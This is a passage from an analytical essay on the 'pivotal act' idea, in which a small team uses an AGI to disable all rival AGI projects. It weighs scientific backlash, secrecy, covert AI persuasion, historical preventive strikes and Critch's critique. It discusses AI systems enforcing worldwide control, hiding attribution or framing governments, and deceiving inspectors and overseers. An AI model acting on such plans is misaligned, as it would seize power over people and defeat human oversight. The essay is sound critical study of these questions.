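The copies would also need to be willing to work. Van Merwijk thought some members of the team might turn against the project after the act. If they did, faithful copies of them could do the same and refuse.

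## Is the backlash tolerable if the act buys enough time?

Bensinger's main reply to the backfire argument was that humanity could safely spend decades arguing about the act once the acute risk period was over. This implies that the isolated team would not have to finish the research, because others could return to it when they were ready. He was optimistic that civilisation would eventually make sane choices if it survived, and he cared much less about how people would judge whoever had saved it.

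Bensinger can therefore grant that scientists would condemn the group and even come to despise alignment research. If the halt lasted long enough, help from them or their students would still be useful decades later, and other people could do the work if the group failed on its own.

If scientists boycotted alignment research in response to a pivotal act, the main harm would be lost time. The backlash is therefore tolerable only if the act provides more time than is lost to the boycott.

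### How long the pause must last

Suppose that solving alignment takes W researcher-years of work. The team has n members, the full field has N (including the team), and outside researchers stay away for R years before they all return. In those R years the team does nR researcher-years of work. That leaves W − nR for the full field, which needs (W − nR)/N years to finish. The pause must therefore last at least

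R + (W − nR)/N years.

Suppose the work takes 10,000 researcher-years, the team has 20 members, and the full field has 1,000. With no backlash, the field finishes in 10 years. If outsiders stay away for 15 years, the team completes 300 researcher-years of work in that time and the full field needs another 9.7 years to finish, so the pause has to last about 25 years. If outsiders never return, the team needs 500 years.

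The team is so small compared with the field that a boycott lengthens the necessary pause by almost as long as the boycott lasts. A boycott as long as the Allied scientists' boycott of their German colleagues, which ended after about seven years, would raise the minimum pause in this example from 10 years to about 17. The pause would need to last centuries only if nearly everyone joined a permanent boycott. If the field instead shrank permanently by 14 per cent, about as much as citations fell in busy research fields after a retraction, it would still finish in under 12 years.

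AI labour could remove the need for outsiders. If AI systems made the team fifty times as productive, its 20 members would do the work of 1,000 people and finish in 10 years, before the boycott ended. (Once the team can finish alone within R years, the minimum is W divided by the team's effective size.) But today's AI agents are much better at engineering than at judging research. Suppose they speed up four-fifths of the work fiftyfold and leave the other 2,000 researcher-years to people. Working alone, the team would need eight years for the automated part and another hundred for the rest. Outsiders would still be very valuable, because if they returned after 15 years, the whole job would take about 17.

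Nobody knows W, and Bensinger expected the full problem to take centuries of thinking time. The formula also holds only if researchers are interchangeable and any number of them can divide up the work. Some of the work may have to happen in sequence, in which case the boycott may do less harm. For example, if humanity waits for a generation of people with enhanced intelligence, as MIRI's leaders have suggested, those people will need twenty years or more to grow up and train, so a fifteen-year boycott could end before they were ready to start.

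Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. A field does not return to full strength after fifteen years of contempt, because experienced researchers retire and students choose other subjects. Researchers also need chips, which the act may have destroyed. And with no AGI in sight, governments and donors might see little reason to pay for alignment research to use the extra time, even if they had forgiven the group.

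### A pause that might fail

The formula gives the length of pause the research requires, but nobody could be sure in advance that the pause would last that long. The table assumes that the pause has the same chance of collapsing every year, and shows how likely it is to last the 10 years needed if there is no backlash and the 25 years needed if there is a 15-year boycott.

| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years |
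|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 88% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% |

If the pause is very secure, the boycott lowers the chance of success by seven percentage points, which anyone who otherwise expects extinction would gladly accept. If the pause has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year, the boycott lowers the chance of success by 27 points.

Bensinger expected the risk of collapse to fall over time because he thought the group would widen its lead over everyone else. As it learned to align its AI for more tasks, it would have more ways to defend itself. But this depends on the group making progress in alignment while isolated, which van Merwijk doubted it could do. Even if the group didn't have to solve the whole problem, it would have to solve enough of it to keep its lead.

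### What governments would do

Bensinger guessed that the world would "roll over" for ten years or so, saying there were precedents for great powers being surprisingly passive and wary of direct conflict. He preferred not to rely on such passivity, so the group would have to be able to stop others from rebuilding even if they resisted. In the example, ten years is just enough without a backlash but falls fifteen years short if outsiders boycott the research throughout.

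A commenter on Andrew Critch's essay criticising plans for pivotal acts argued that every government would regard a successful team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Those governments would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on, in a more hostile world that encouraged them to race. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, it would probably also have to become the government or win over the existing ones. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

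A commenter who defended pivotal acts answered that military strength was not strictly necessary. For example, the group might set up a system that kept disabling chips, was very hard to remove and did little else. The commenter expected people to find ways around whatever definition of a chip the system used. Van Merwijk feared that the police would arrest the team. If that happened while such a system was running, the pause might continue, but alignment researchers could not get chips either, and nobody could make an exception for them.

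People may forgive one drastic act over time, but a group that ruled the world and kept inspecting factories and disabling computers would give them new grievances every year. The fifteen years might not begin until the group handed its powers to a body that people accepted.

Van Merwijk suspects that such a group could just as well build a permanent AI security service, which weakens his own prediction of a backfire. He wasn't confident of this, because a permanent service might have to monitor software everywhere, which could be harder than destroying hardware. But if he is right, the pause would have no deadline, and alignment research could even take 500 years. Scientists' contempt would then be fatal only if the group could stop everyone for a while but not permanently.

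Governments might also act before the group did. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that rival states would not accept an imminent American monopoly on power, and expects them to deter it by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing to build it makes war between great powers more likely. Both arguments concern states, but a private team that planned to disarm everyone would give governments at least as much reason to intervene.

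The danger is greater if AI improves gradually. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that in this case the first AGI could not rely on miraculous new technology. It would have to sabotage rival projects through their software and then monitor the world for new ones, which might fail or escalate to nuclear war. One commenter objected that the post also expects the first attacker to win, which implies that a pivotal act is feasible, since winning requires being able to prevent new AGIs. The post's author accepted this but replied that a successful act could still be difficult and bloody. A bloodier act would probably provoke a longer boycott, which would use up more of the time gained.

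### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had atomic bombs.

The Soviet Union began a crash programme almost at once, although the war had devastated the country. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree setting up a committee to direct it, the historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The scientists finished twenty months after the government's target date, but still years before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought likely.

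In open confrontations, Soviet leaders were much more careful. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the Berlin crisis, describes how they withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946, stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits, and accepted an American refusal to give them an occupation zone in Japan. In June 1948 they blockaded the land routes to West Berlin, despite the American nuclear monopoly, because they feared a West German state allied with their enemies. But they let the airlift through, made no preparations for a wider war, and lifted the blockade without getting what they wanted. The study attributes part of this restraint to fear of the bomb, though it acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

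This partly supports Bensinger, since the Soviet Union avoided a direct fight with an opponent with a terrifying new weapon, but it did not submit. Holloway writes that the bomb made Soviet leaders cautious but also less willing to compromise, because they feared that any concession would invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". Avoiding war gave him time to build his own bomb.

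The Americans also misjudged how long they had. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, recounts that CIA analysts named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and repeated this five days before the test. They thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium, and they trusted the West's controls on ore and equipment. Yet they knew that a chemical plant in East Germany was shipping the Soviet Union thirty tons of very pure calcium a month, a quantity useful only for making uranium metal. The United States produced just three to five tons of calcium a year. Analysts calculated that so much calcium implied far more uranium than the known reserves could supply, but they chose to believe the geological surveys. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the CIA office responsible was so focused on Soviet intentions that it treated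 the nuclear question as marginal.

A group enforcing a pause on AGI would depend on the same kind of intelligence about its rivals. If it expected them to need eight years to build AGI and they needed four, it could lose control before it knew anything was wrong. The group would have better tools than the CIA had in 1949, including an AGI, but its rivals would know they were being watched and would hide their work.

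The main weakness of the comparison is that the United States never tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. Gentile describes how the idea of preventive war spread among Americans after 1945 but conflicted with the ideal of never striking first, so leaders often advocated it cryptically. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but "didn't push it".

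The military record makes this doubtful. The United States had nine warheads in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948, and until mid-1948 only about thirty to thirty-five aircraft could carry them. When the new head of Strategic Air Command ordered a simulated attack late that year, not one crew hit its target. In May 1949 a military committee found that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe within about six months. Destroying a few laboratories and reactors would have taken less force than defeating the country, but the Americans knew too little about the Soviet programme to be sure of stopping it.

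The monopoly therefore shows what a great power does when a rival gains a huge advantage but does not enforce it. A group with an aligned AGI might have a far larger advantage, and by definition would keep using it. The historical case does not support the hope that fear alone will make others stop trying.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began ten years later, and many people concluded that the strike had worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as fifteen years.

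The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. An International Atomic Energy Agency official estimated that it could yield enough for one bomb every four years if Iraq evaded all inspections. French technicians were constantly on site, and making one bomb would have involved about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. The French would also have noticed the extra demand for fuel and could have cut off the supply.

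Reiter also argues that the strike made Saddam Hussein more determined. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, though Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts the increase at tenfold. Iraq also hid the work. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while Iraqi scientists enriched uranium elsewhere. One former weapons inspector estimated that they could have had enough for two bombs by 1995.

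Reiter's critics point to the same facts. The researcher Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, thinks it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met problems it could not overcome before 1991. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* also argues that the strike devastated the programme, but agrees that it hardened Saddam's desire for nuclear weapons. The Duelfer Report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons programmes, links the loss of the reactor to a more secret enrichment effort by the mid-1980s, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

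Later research based on new Iraqi sources combines the two views. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before but also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. This account seems the most convincing because it explains both the delay and the larger effort. On this view, the strike gained Israel some time on one technical route but made Iraq more determined to build a bomb.

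Nobody knows what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The strike also didn't have to prevent an Iraqi bomb indefinitely, because the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991 and sanctions and inspections followed. A much larger coalition ended the programme, using far more intrusive methods than a two-minute raid. Reiter's wider study of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons concludes that preventive attacks generally fail to delay their spread, but there are few cases to learn from. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, counted only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear sites.

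The brief also suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the target is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and its leaders have stronger reasons to do so. In AI, the United States and China would be in the second group. If their chips were destroyed, they would still have thousands of people who knew how to design replacements and train models on them.

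### The same hostility makes the pause longer and weaker

In his reply, Bensinger treats the backlash as a delay in research and the danger of rebuilding as a separate military problem. But the same people are involved in both. A machine learning researcher who has lost her laboratory and despises the group will refuse to help with alignment, and she is also the person a government would recruit for a secret project to rebuild, as Saddam recruited thousands of scientists after 1981. If the scientific community were bitter, alignment research would therefore need a longer pause, and the pause would be more likely to end early.

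The pause could become harder to police over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous AGI every two years, a secret project would need about a thirtieth of the original hardware after ten years, and less than a five-thousandth after twenty-five. Progress would probably be slower if researchers had few chips for experiments. But even with slow progress, the group would be searching for much smaller projects by the end of a fifteen-year boycott.

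Some features of AI favour the enforcer. The most advanced chips come from a few very large factories that depend on extremely specialised machines, and nobody could hide such a factory as easily as Iraq hid its centrifuges. The group would also have better technology than anyone else, and could strike again whenever somebody rebuilt. The Belfer Center doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution to nuclear proliferation, and thinks an attacker must also address the target's reasons for wanting the weapon. Still, no state has ever had the kind of superiority over its rivals that Bensinger imagines.

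If the group can detect and stop every new project for decades, his reply succeeds, and the backlash causes only a delay, though a damaging one. If it acts once and relies on fear, the two historical cases suggest a pause of roughly four to fifteen years, and perhaps less against a major power that already knows how to build advanced AI. That might be enough time if there were no backlash, but probably not if the backlash lasted for long.

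The group could make the pause more secure by giving other countries a reason to want it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* ends with the hope that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the AGI's benefits widely enough to win other governments' support. Scientists would also find it easier to forgive a group that did this. But the governments it had just disarmed would have to believe the offer.

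## Could secrecy or persuasion prevent the backlash?

Scientists can't boycott a group they haven't identified, and even if they identify it, a good enough campaign might persuade them not to boycott it. Van Merwijk, who considered both possibilities in 2022, thought that preventing the backlash would take so much secrecy and propaganda that the group's AI would have to model people anyway.

### The dilemma

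A pivotal act is appealing partly because the AI behind it could be limited. An AGI that designs machines and knows little about people has fewer ways to go wrong than one that understands everything. But a group can't use the limited AGI to hide the act or win scientists over, so it must expect the backlash. If the group instead builds an AGI that understands people well enough to do those things, it has to align something close to the powerful general system the plan was meant to avoid.

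Secrecy and propaganda are much older than AI. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the American public until Hiroshima, although it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. But it had an army, censors and a war to justify them, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it. A team of twenty or fifty people has neither an army nor censors, so van Merwijk was probably right that its AI would have to handle the secrecy and propaganda.

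The dilemma leaves out honest persuasion. The group could admit what it had done, publish its reasons and have its members argue for them. This wouldn't require AI, but people who had never believed in the danger would be hard to convince.

### An AI that knows only physics

Bensinger replied that the pivotal acts he found promising needed almost no human modelling. He imagined an AGI that thinks about physics within a small volume of space, produces a few complicated machines there, and does not think about or steer the rest of the world. A team on the Moon or Mars, or deep in the Earth's crust, would be out of reach, so its AI would not have to anticipate soldiers or missiles. Alternatively, emulated human researchers could do any necessary thinking about people.

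Moving the team to the Moon addresses the worry that a government would kill or arrest them, but it would not change what scientists think. If anything, it would make it harder for the team to work with scientists.

Van Merwijk himself suggested a compromise in which the team would restrict the AI's idea of a person to a few safe abstractions, such as a soldier with a gun. That might be enough for the AI to recognise an attack, and the thought gave him some pause. But he added that it did not affect his point about scientists, and he was right. To win over a hostile researcher, an AI needs to know what she believes, what she values and whom she trusts, and the restriction would remove that knowledge.

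Bensinger claimed only that humanity could live with the backlash, not that the group could prevent it. The dilemma is therefore a problem only for defenders of a pivotal act who doubt that the pause would outlast a boycott.

### Why keep an AI ignorant of people?

An earlier version of Bensinger's precaution appears in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which urged researchers to put more effort into building safe AGI that does not model people. Garrabrant worked at MIRI, which also published the essay, and Bensinger commented on a draft.

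Their first reason is that developers can check an AGI's work more reliably if it hasn't learned about people. Suppose an AGI designs a transport system for a new city, and its developers inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AGI has learned about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has also learned what inspectors like to see, it may have found a design that merely looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

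To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of the designs an AGI might propose are good, and that inspectors approve all of those. If they also approve 5 per cent of the bad designs, an approved design has a 69 per cent chance of being good. If the AGI's knowledge of people helps it get 60 per cent of the bad designs past equally careful inspectors, the chance falls to 16 per cent, which is not much better than the 10 per cent chance for a design nobody has inspected.

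Building an AGI that doesn't model people would not entirely remove the problem, because developers who reject visibly flawed designs and then adjust the system will gradually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when the developers step in, whereas an AGI that models people can seek their approval all the time.

They also worry about programming errors. An AGI with faulty goals and a good grasp of psychology could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and exploit them. In their words, human modelling "is very close to human manipulation in design space". A small error could also do far more harm in a system that represents human preferences in detail. For example, a reversed sign could make the system pursue what people most want to avoid.

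Kumar and Garrabrant don't present these arguments as decisive. They admit that it is hard to specify a useful task without modelling what people want from it, and that even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI of this kind, which models minds only in ways its developers have approved but understands material objects and technology well enough for some pivotal acts. The entry calls this a very severe restriction, but also one of the few that might make an AI safer without making it useless. One commenter wrote that he would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it thought about people probably had a deeper fault that would show up in some other way. He may be right, but the restriction can still be worth adopting as a precaution when nobody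 has found the fault.

### Present AI systems model people from the start

Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI's knowledge of how people think and what they approve of would spoil an inspection. They pointed out that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The leading AI companies have trained their systems on human text. A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, and it predicts better if it picks up what writers tend to know, want and feel. Companies then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it what people approve of.

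Some impressive systems were trained without data on human behaviour. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from biological data. But neither could plan and carry out a large engineering project. A group might combine many such specialised systems, or try to remove psychology from its training data, though nearly everything people write contains traces of human motives. Nobody has built a general AI either way, and a developer who tried would have to give up the methods that work best while competitors kept using them.

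If AGI develops from present systems, van Merwijk's dilemma will not arise in its original form. The group's AGI will model people whether or not anyone wants it to, so the group could use it for persuasion without building anything extra. But even for a purely physical task, the group would lose the safety margin Bensinger was counting on, and its members would have to check the work of a system that could tailor its output to please them. This supports van Merwijk's broader claim that the act is harder than Bensinger thought, but it also removes one obstacle to preventing the backlash.

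### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading AI models with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person.

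The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

Relative to the control group, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2, debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

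The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions training against it.

A covert campaign would face the same limit. An AI posing as a scientist would have to write at a human pace to be believable, and at that pace it would be only about as persuasive as a well-trained debater, though it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

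Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This would help a group willing to deceive, but it would also be a problem for the group's own members, who would have to rely on what their AI told them about its alignment.

Most of the effect disappeared within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might keep an opinion in place, but nobody has tested that. To hold off a boycott for fifteen years, the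 group's AI might have to keep talking to the world's scientists the whole time, and somebody would probably notice the campaign.

The results also may not apply to angry experts. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger about subjects such as public policy, and the stranger had done them no harm. A researcher whose laboratory the group had destroyed could refuse to talk. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points rather than 7.0), though it was larger among those who started out less favourable. These experiments make it plausible that AI could soften public opinion for a few months, but bringing hostile scientists back to alignment research would require much more.

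### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not agreed to take part. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to someone who has changed their view, or about one for every thirteen comments. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that some of the accounts claimed false identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

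Dataconomy (2025) notes that nobody in the forum reported the accounts during the experiment. The deception came out because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators afterwards. The moderators then accused them of psychological manipulation, and Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

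The university stood by its approval of the project but gave the principal investigator a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible, according to iAfrica. The researchers argued that the value of understanding AI persuasion outweighed the harm.

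Their comments had done no obvious damage, and an open experiment with the same comments would hardly have made the news. People were angry about the deception itself. A group that carried out a pivotal act and then manipulated opinion about it would be blamed for both, and the people it had persuaded would have their own reason to resent it.

Research on AI persuasion continued despite the anger. Hackenburg and colleagues began their first experiment in October 2025, about six months after the scandal, with participants who had consented to be in a study. Researchers with better methods could distance themselves from the Zurich team, much as geneticists had from He Jiankui.

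### Would somebody talk?

If outsiders never find out who carried out the act, they have no group to condemn. They could find out from an insider or work it out themselves.

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of leaks to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Moon landings were faked. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the probability that it has come out after t years is

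L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person gives the secret away in a given year. The exponential turns this yearly rate into a total over the whole period.

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates range from about 4 leaks per million people a year, for PRISM, to about 245, for the FBI.

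If a team of 50 had to keep its secret for ten years, the chance of a leak would be 0.2 per cent at Grimes's lowest rate and 11.5 per cent at his highest. In the earlier example, the whole field needed ten years to finish alignment without a boycott, so on these figures a small team would probably avoid a leak for that long.

Three days after the original paper was published, nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in it in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes had multiplied the current leak rate by the time elapsed, which works only if the number of people who know the secret stays the same. When he let that number fall as people died, the probability that the secret had already come out eventually fell too, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing rate over time, so the probability can only rise. The correction doesn't change the result for a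 constant team of 50.

The estimates of p are much less reliable than the formula. For PRISM, Grimes assumed that all 30,000 employees of the agency knew the secret. If only 1,000 did, p would be thirty times higher, and the team of 50 would have a 6 per cent chance of exposure instead of 0.2 per cent. On the other hand, p may be too high, because all three secrets came out and the calculation can't include secrets that nobody has exposed. Grimes acknowledges both problems. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) also concedes that a few people might in principle keep a single event secret.

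All three secrets came out because an insider objected to what colleagues were doing. Van Merwijk thought some of the team might be appalled after the act, and people who have just seen damage they helped cause are probably far more likely to talk than an average government employee. If p were ten times Grimes's highest estimate, the chance of exposure within ten years would be about 68 per cent. The chance would be the same if p were at his highest estimate and 500 people knew, counting funders, suppliers and families. Leaks would be a serious risk, but a small and loyal team might avoid them.

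### How investigators identify someone without a leak

Grimes's model deliberately ignores outsiders, who pose the greater threat to the secret. Stuxnet shows how much outsiders can work out. It was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It had been circulating for at least a year when a security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Until then, the breakdowns had looked ordinary to the Iranian engineers.

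Once specialists had a copy of the Stuxnet worm, they could study it without help from its makers. It spread widely but did damage only when it found machinery set up like the equipment at Natanz, which revealed the target. Its complexity pointed to a well-funded team with detailed knowledge of the plant, most likely working for a state, and few states had both the ability and a strong motive. In September 2010 the German engineer Ralph Langner argued publicly that the target was Iran's nuclear programme, though he guessed the wrong site at first. By early 2011 he was naming the United States as the leading force behind the worm, with Israel involved.

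That was only an inference. Much of the confirmation came in 2012 from officials who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, and neither government has formally admitted responsibility. But scientists can shun a group on weaker evidence than a court would require.

A pivotal act would be easier to attribute than Stuxnet. AGI projects would stop worldwide, which nobody could mistake for ordinary breakdowns. Only a handful of organisations could have built an AI capable of the act, and the motive has been public for years. Every major government would investigate. The group responsible would also have to keep intervening to stop others from rebuilding, and each intervention would provide more evidence.

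The group's AI might be much better at hiding its involvement than any intelligence agency. It might even plant evidence against someone else, though framing a government could start a war. Attribution also isn't always quick when nobody confesses. In the Hugging Face incident, it took about a week and depended on OpenAI's own admission. Still, to fool every government for years, the AI would need an excellent understanding of how investigators think, so the group would again be relying on human modelling.

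Hiding who carried out the act could even make the backlash worse. After other scandals, innocent colleagues protected their field by disowning the culprit. If nobody knew who the culprit was, every alignment researcher would be a suspect and none could prove their innocence. Governments might then shut down the whole field as a precaution.

Secrecy would also make it hard for the group to do much of what it needs to do, such as state its terms and offer to share the benefits of its AI. And the group could not ask outside researchers to examine its AGI without revealing that it had one.

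### After the deception came out

A defender of the act who relies on secrecy must assume that nobody on the team talks, that investigators fail, and that the group can enforce a worldwide halt without revealing itself. One who relies on persuasion must assume that the AI's effects last or that it can keep renewing them, and that its owners can control a system so good at influencing people. Bensinger accepts the backlash, so he needs neither set of assumptions. But he needs an AGI that hardly models people, and current AI development is not heading towards one.

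Van Merwijk has to assume that outsiders identify the group and that no campaign, honest or otherwise, wins back enough scientists in time. The first assumption seems very safe, because the chance that a group could hide for ten years is probably below one in ten. The second is weaker, because he ruled out propaganda on the basis that it required an AI that models people, and such AIs now exist. The evidence so far still favours him, mainly because the effects of persuasion fade quickly.

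Discovery would matter little if it came after the team had solved alignment with outsiders' unwitting help, because angry outsiders could no longer withhold that help. Institutions can also survive exposure. Congress renewed the law behind the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme in 2018 and 2024, after the programme had become public. But the agency had government support, which a group that had acted alone would lack.

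Some of the support might last even if people learned how the group had won it. If an AI had persuaded a scientist with true claims about the dangers of AGI, she could check them and still agree. But she would be much less likely to keep trusting the people who had sent the AI. The research on retractions supports this, since fraud did more harm than honest error.

The damage would be especially bad for alignment research, because one of its main aims is to stop AI systems from deceiving people. The group would eventually have to convince the world that its AGI was safe, even though that AGI had already deceived people on the group's orders.

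## Does the damage begin with the plan, and would acting jointly avoid it?

Van Merwijk's six steps start after the act, when outsiders find out who did it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued two months earlier that the harm starts as soon as a group decides to aim for such an act. If he is right, the plan can make the world less safe even if the group never carries it out.

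### What the intention does

Critch's April 2022 essay is about institutions that plan to use their own or an ally's AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts sabotage, threats and AI-written propaganda as force, even if they injure no one.

Such an institution has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring organisations, which would then stop wanting to work with them. So the isolation van Merwijk predicted after the act would begin years before it.

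Critch also expects distrust within the team. A few close friends can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but a growing company can't, especially when employees move between it and its rivals. Colleagues may take a new employee's ordinary doubts as a sign that she will betray the plan. If the team eventually controls a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly.

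The rivals would probably learn of the plan from departing staff. They would fear losing any say over the future, and some would fear for their own safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch thinks this fear would make them race harder and take more risks.

Suppose two equally capable companies are building AGI, and each values coming first at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. A careful company has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. Rushing raises that chance to 70 per cent but adds a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. If coming second to an ordinary competitor is worth 0.6, being careful is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and rushing is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.79, so the company has a slight reason to be careful. But if it expects the winner to shut it down, coming second is worth nothing. Being careful is then worth 0.50 and rushing 0.63, so it has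 a reason to rush.

One commenter on the essay doubted that such plans matter much to the race, because companies already have more than enough reasons to race. In the example, if coming second to an ordinary competitor is worth only 0.2, being careful is worth 0.60 and rushing about 0.68, so the company rushes whether or not its rival plans a pivotal act.

OpenAI's early history offers some evidence for both sides. In a 2017 email that became public in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company, Ilya Sutskever told Musk, a fellow founder, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and said that he and a colleague shared this fear but were also uneasy about how much control Musk himself wanted. Suspicion of a rival's intentions helped produce another competitor, and the founders began to distrust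 one another, much as Critch predicts. But Hassabis had announced no plan to shut anyone down. If companies already suspect the worst of each other without a declared plan, declaring one may not change their behavior much.

The same commenter pointed out that an aligned AGI might stop other projects from ending the world without being told to, because almost any long-term task fails if the world ends. Rivals would have to plan for that possibility no matter how peaceful its developers were. Such behavior is plausible for an AGI that pursues broad goals on its own, but much less so for the narrowly restricted system that MIRI had in mind.

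### Who should be able to switch things off

Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible state builds AGI unsafely. He would much rather have precise tools of this kind than bombs or brainwashing. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build and use these tools.

Apart from how rivals would feel, he argues that any large intrusion into other people's property is dangerous, and that a company letting its AGI direct one would add the risk that the AGI was deceiving the company.

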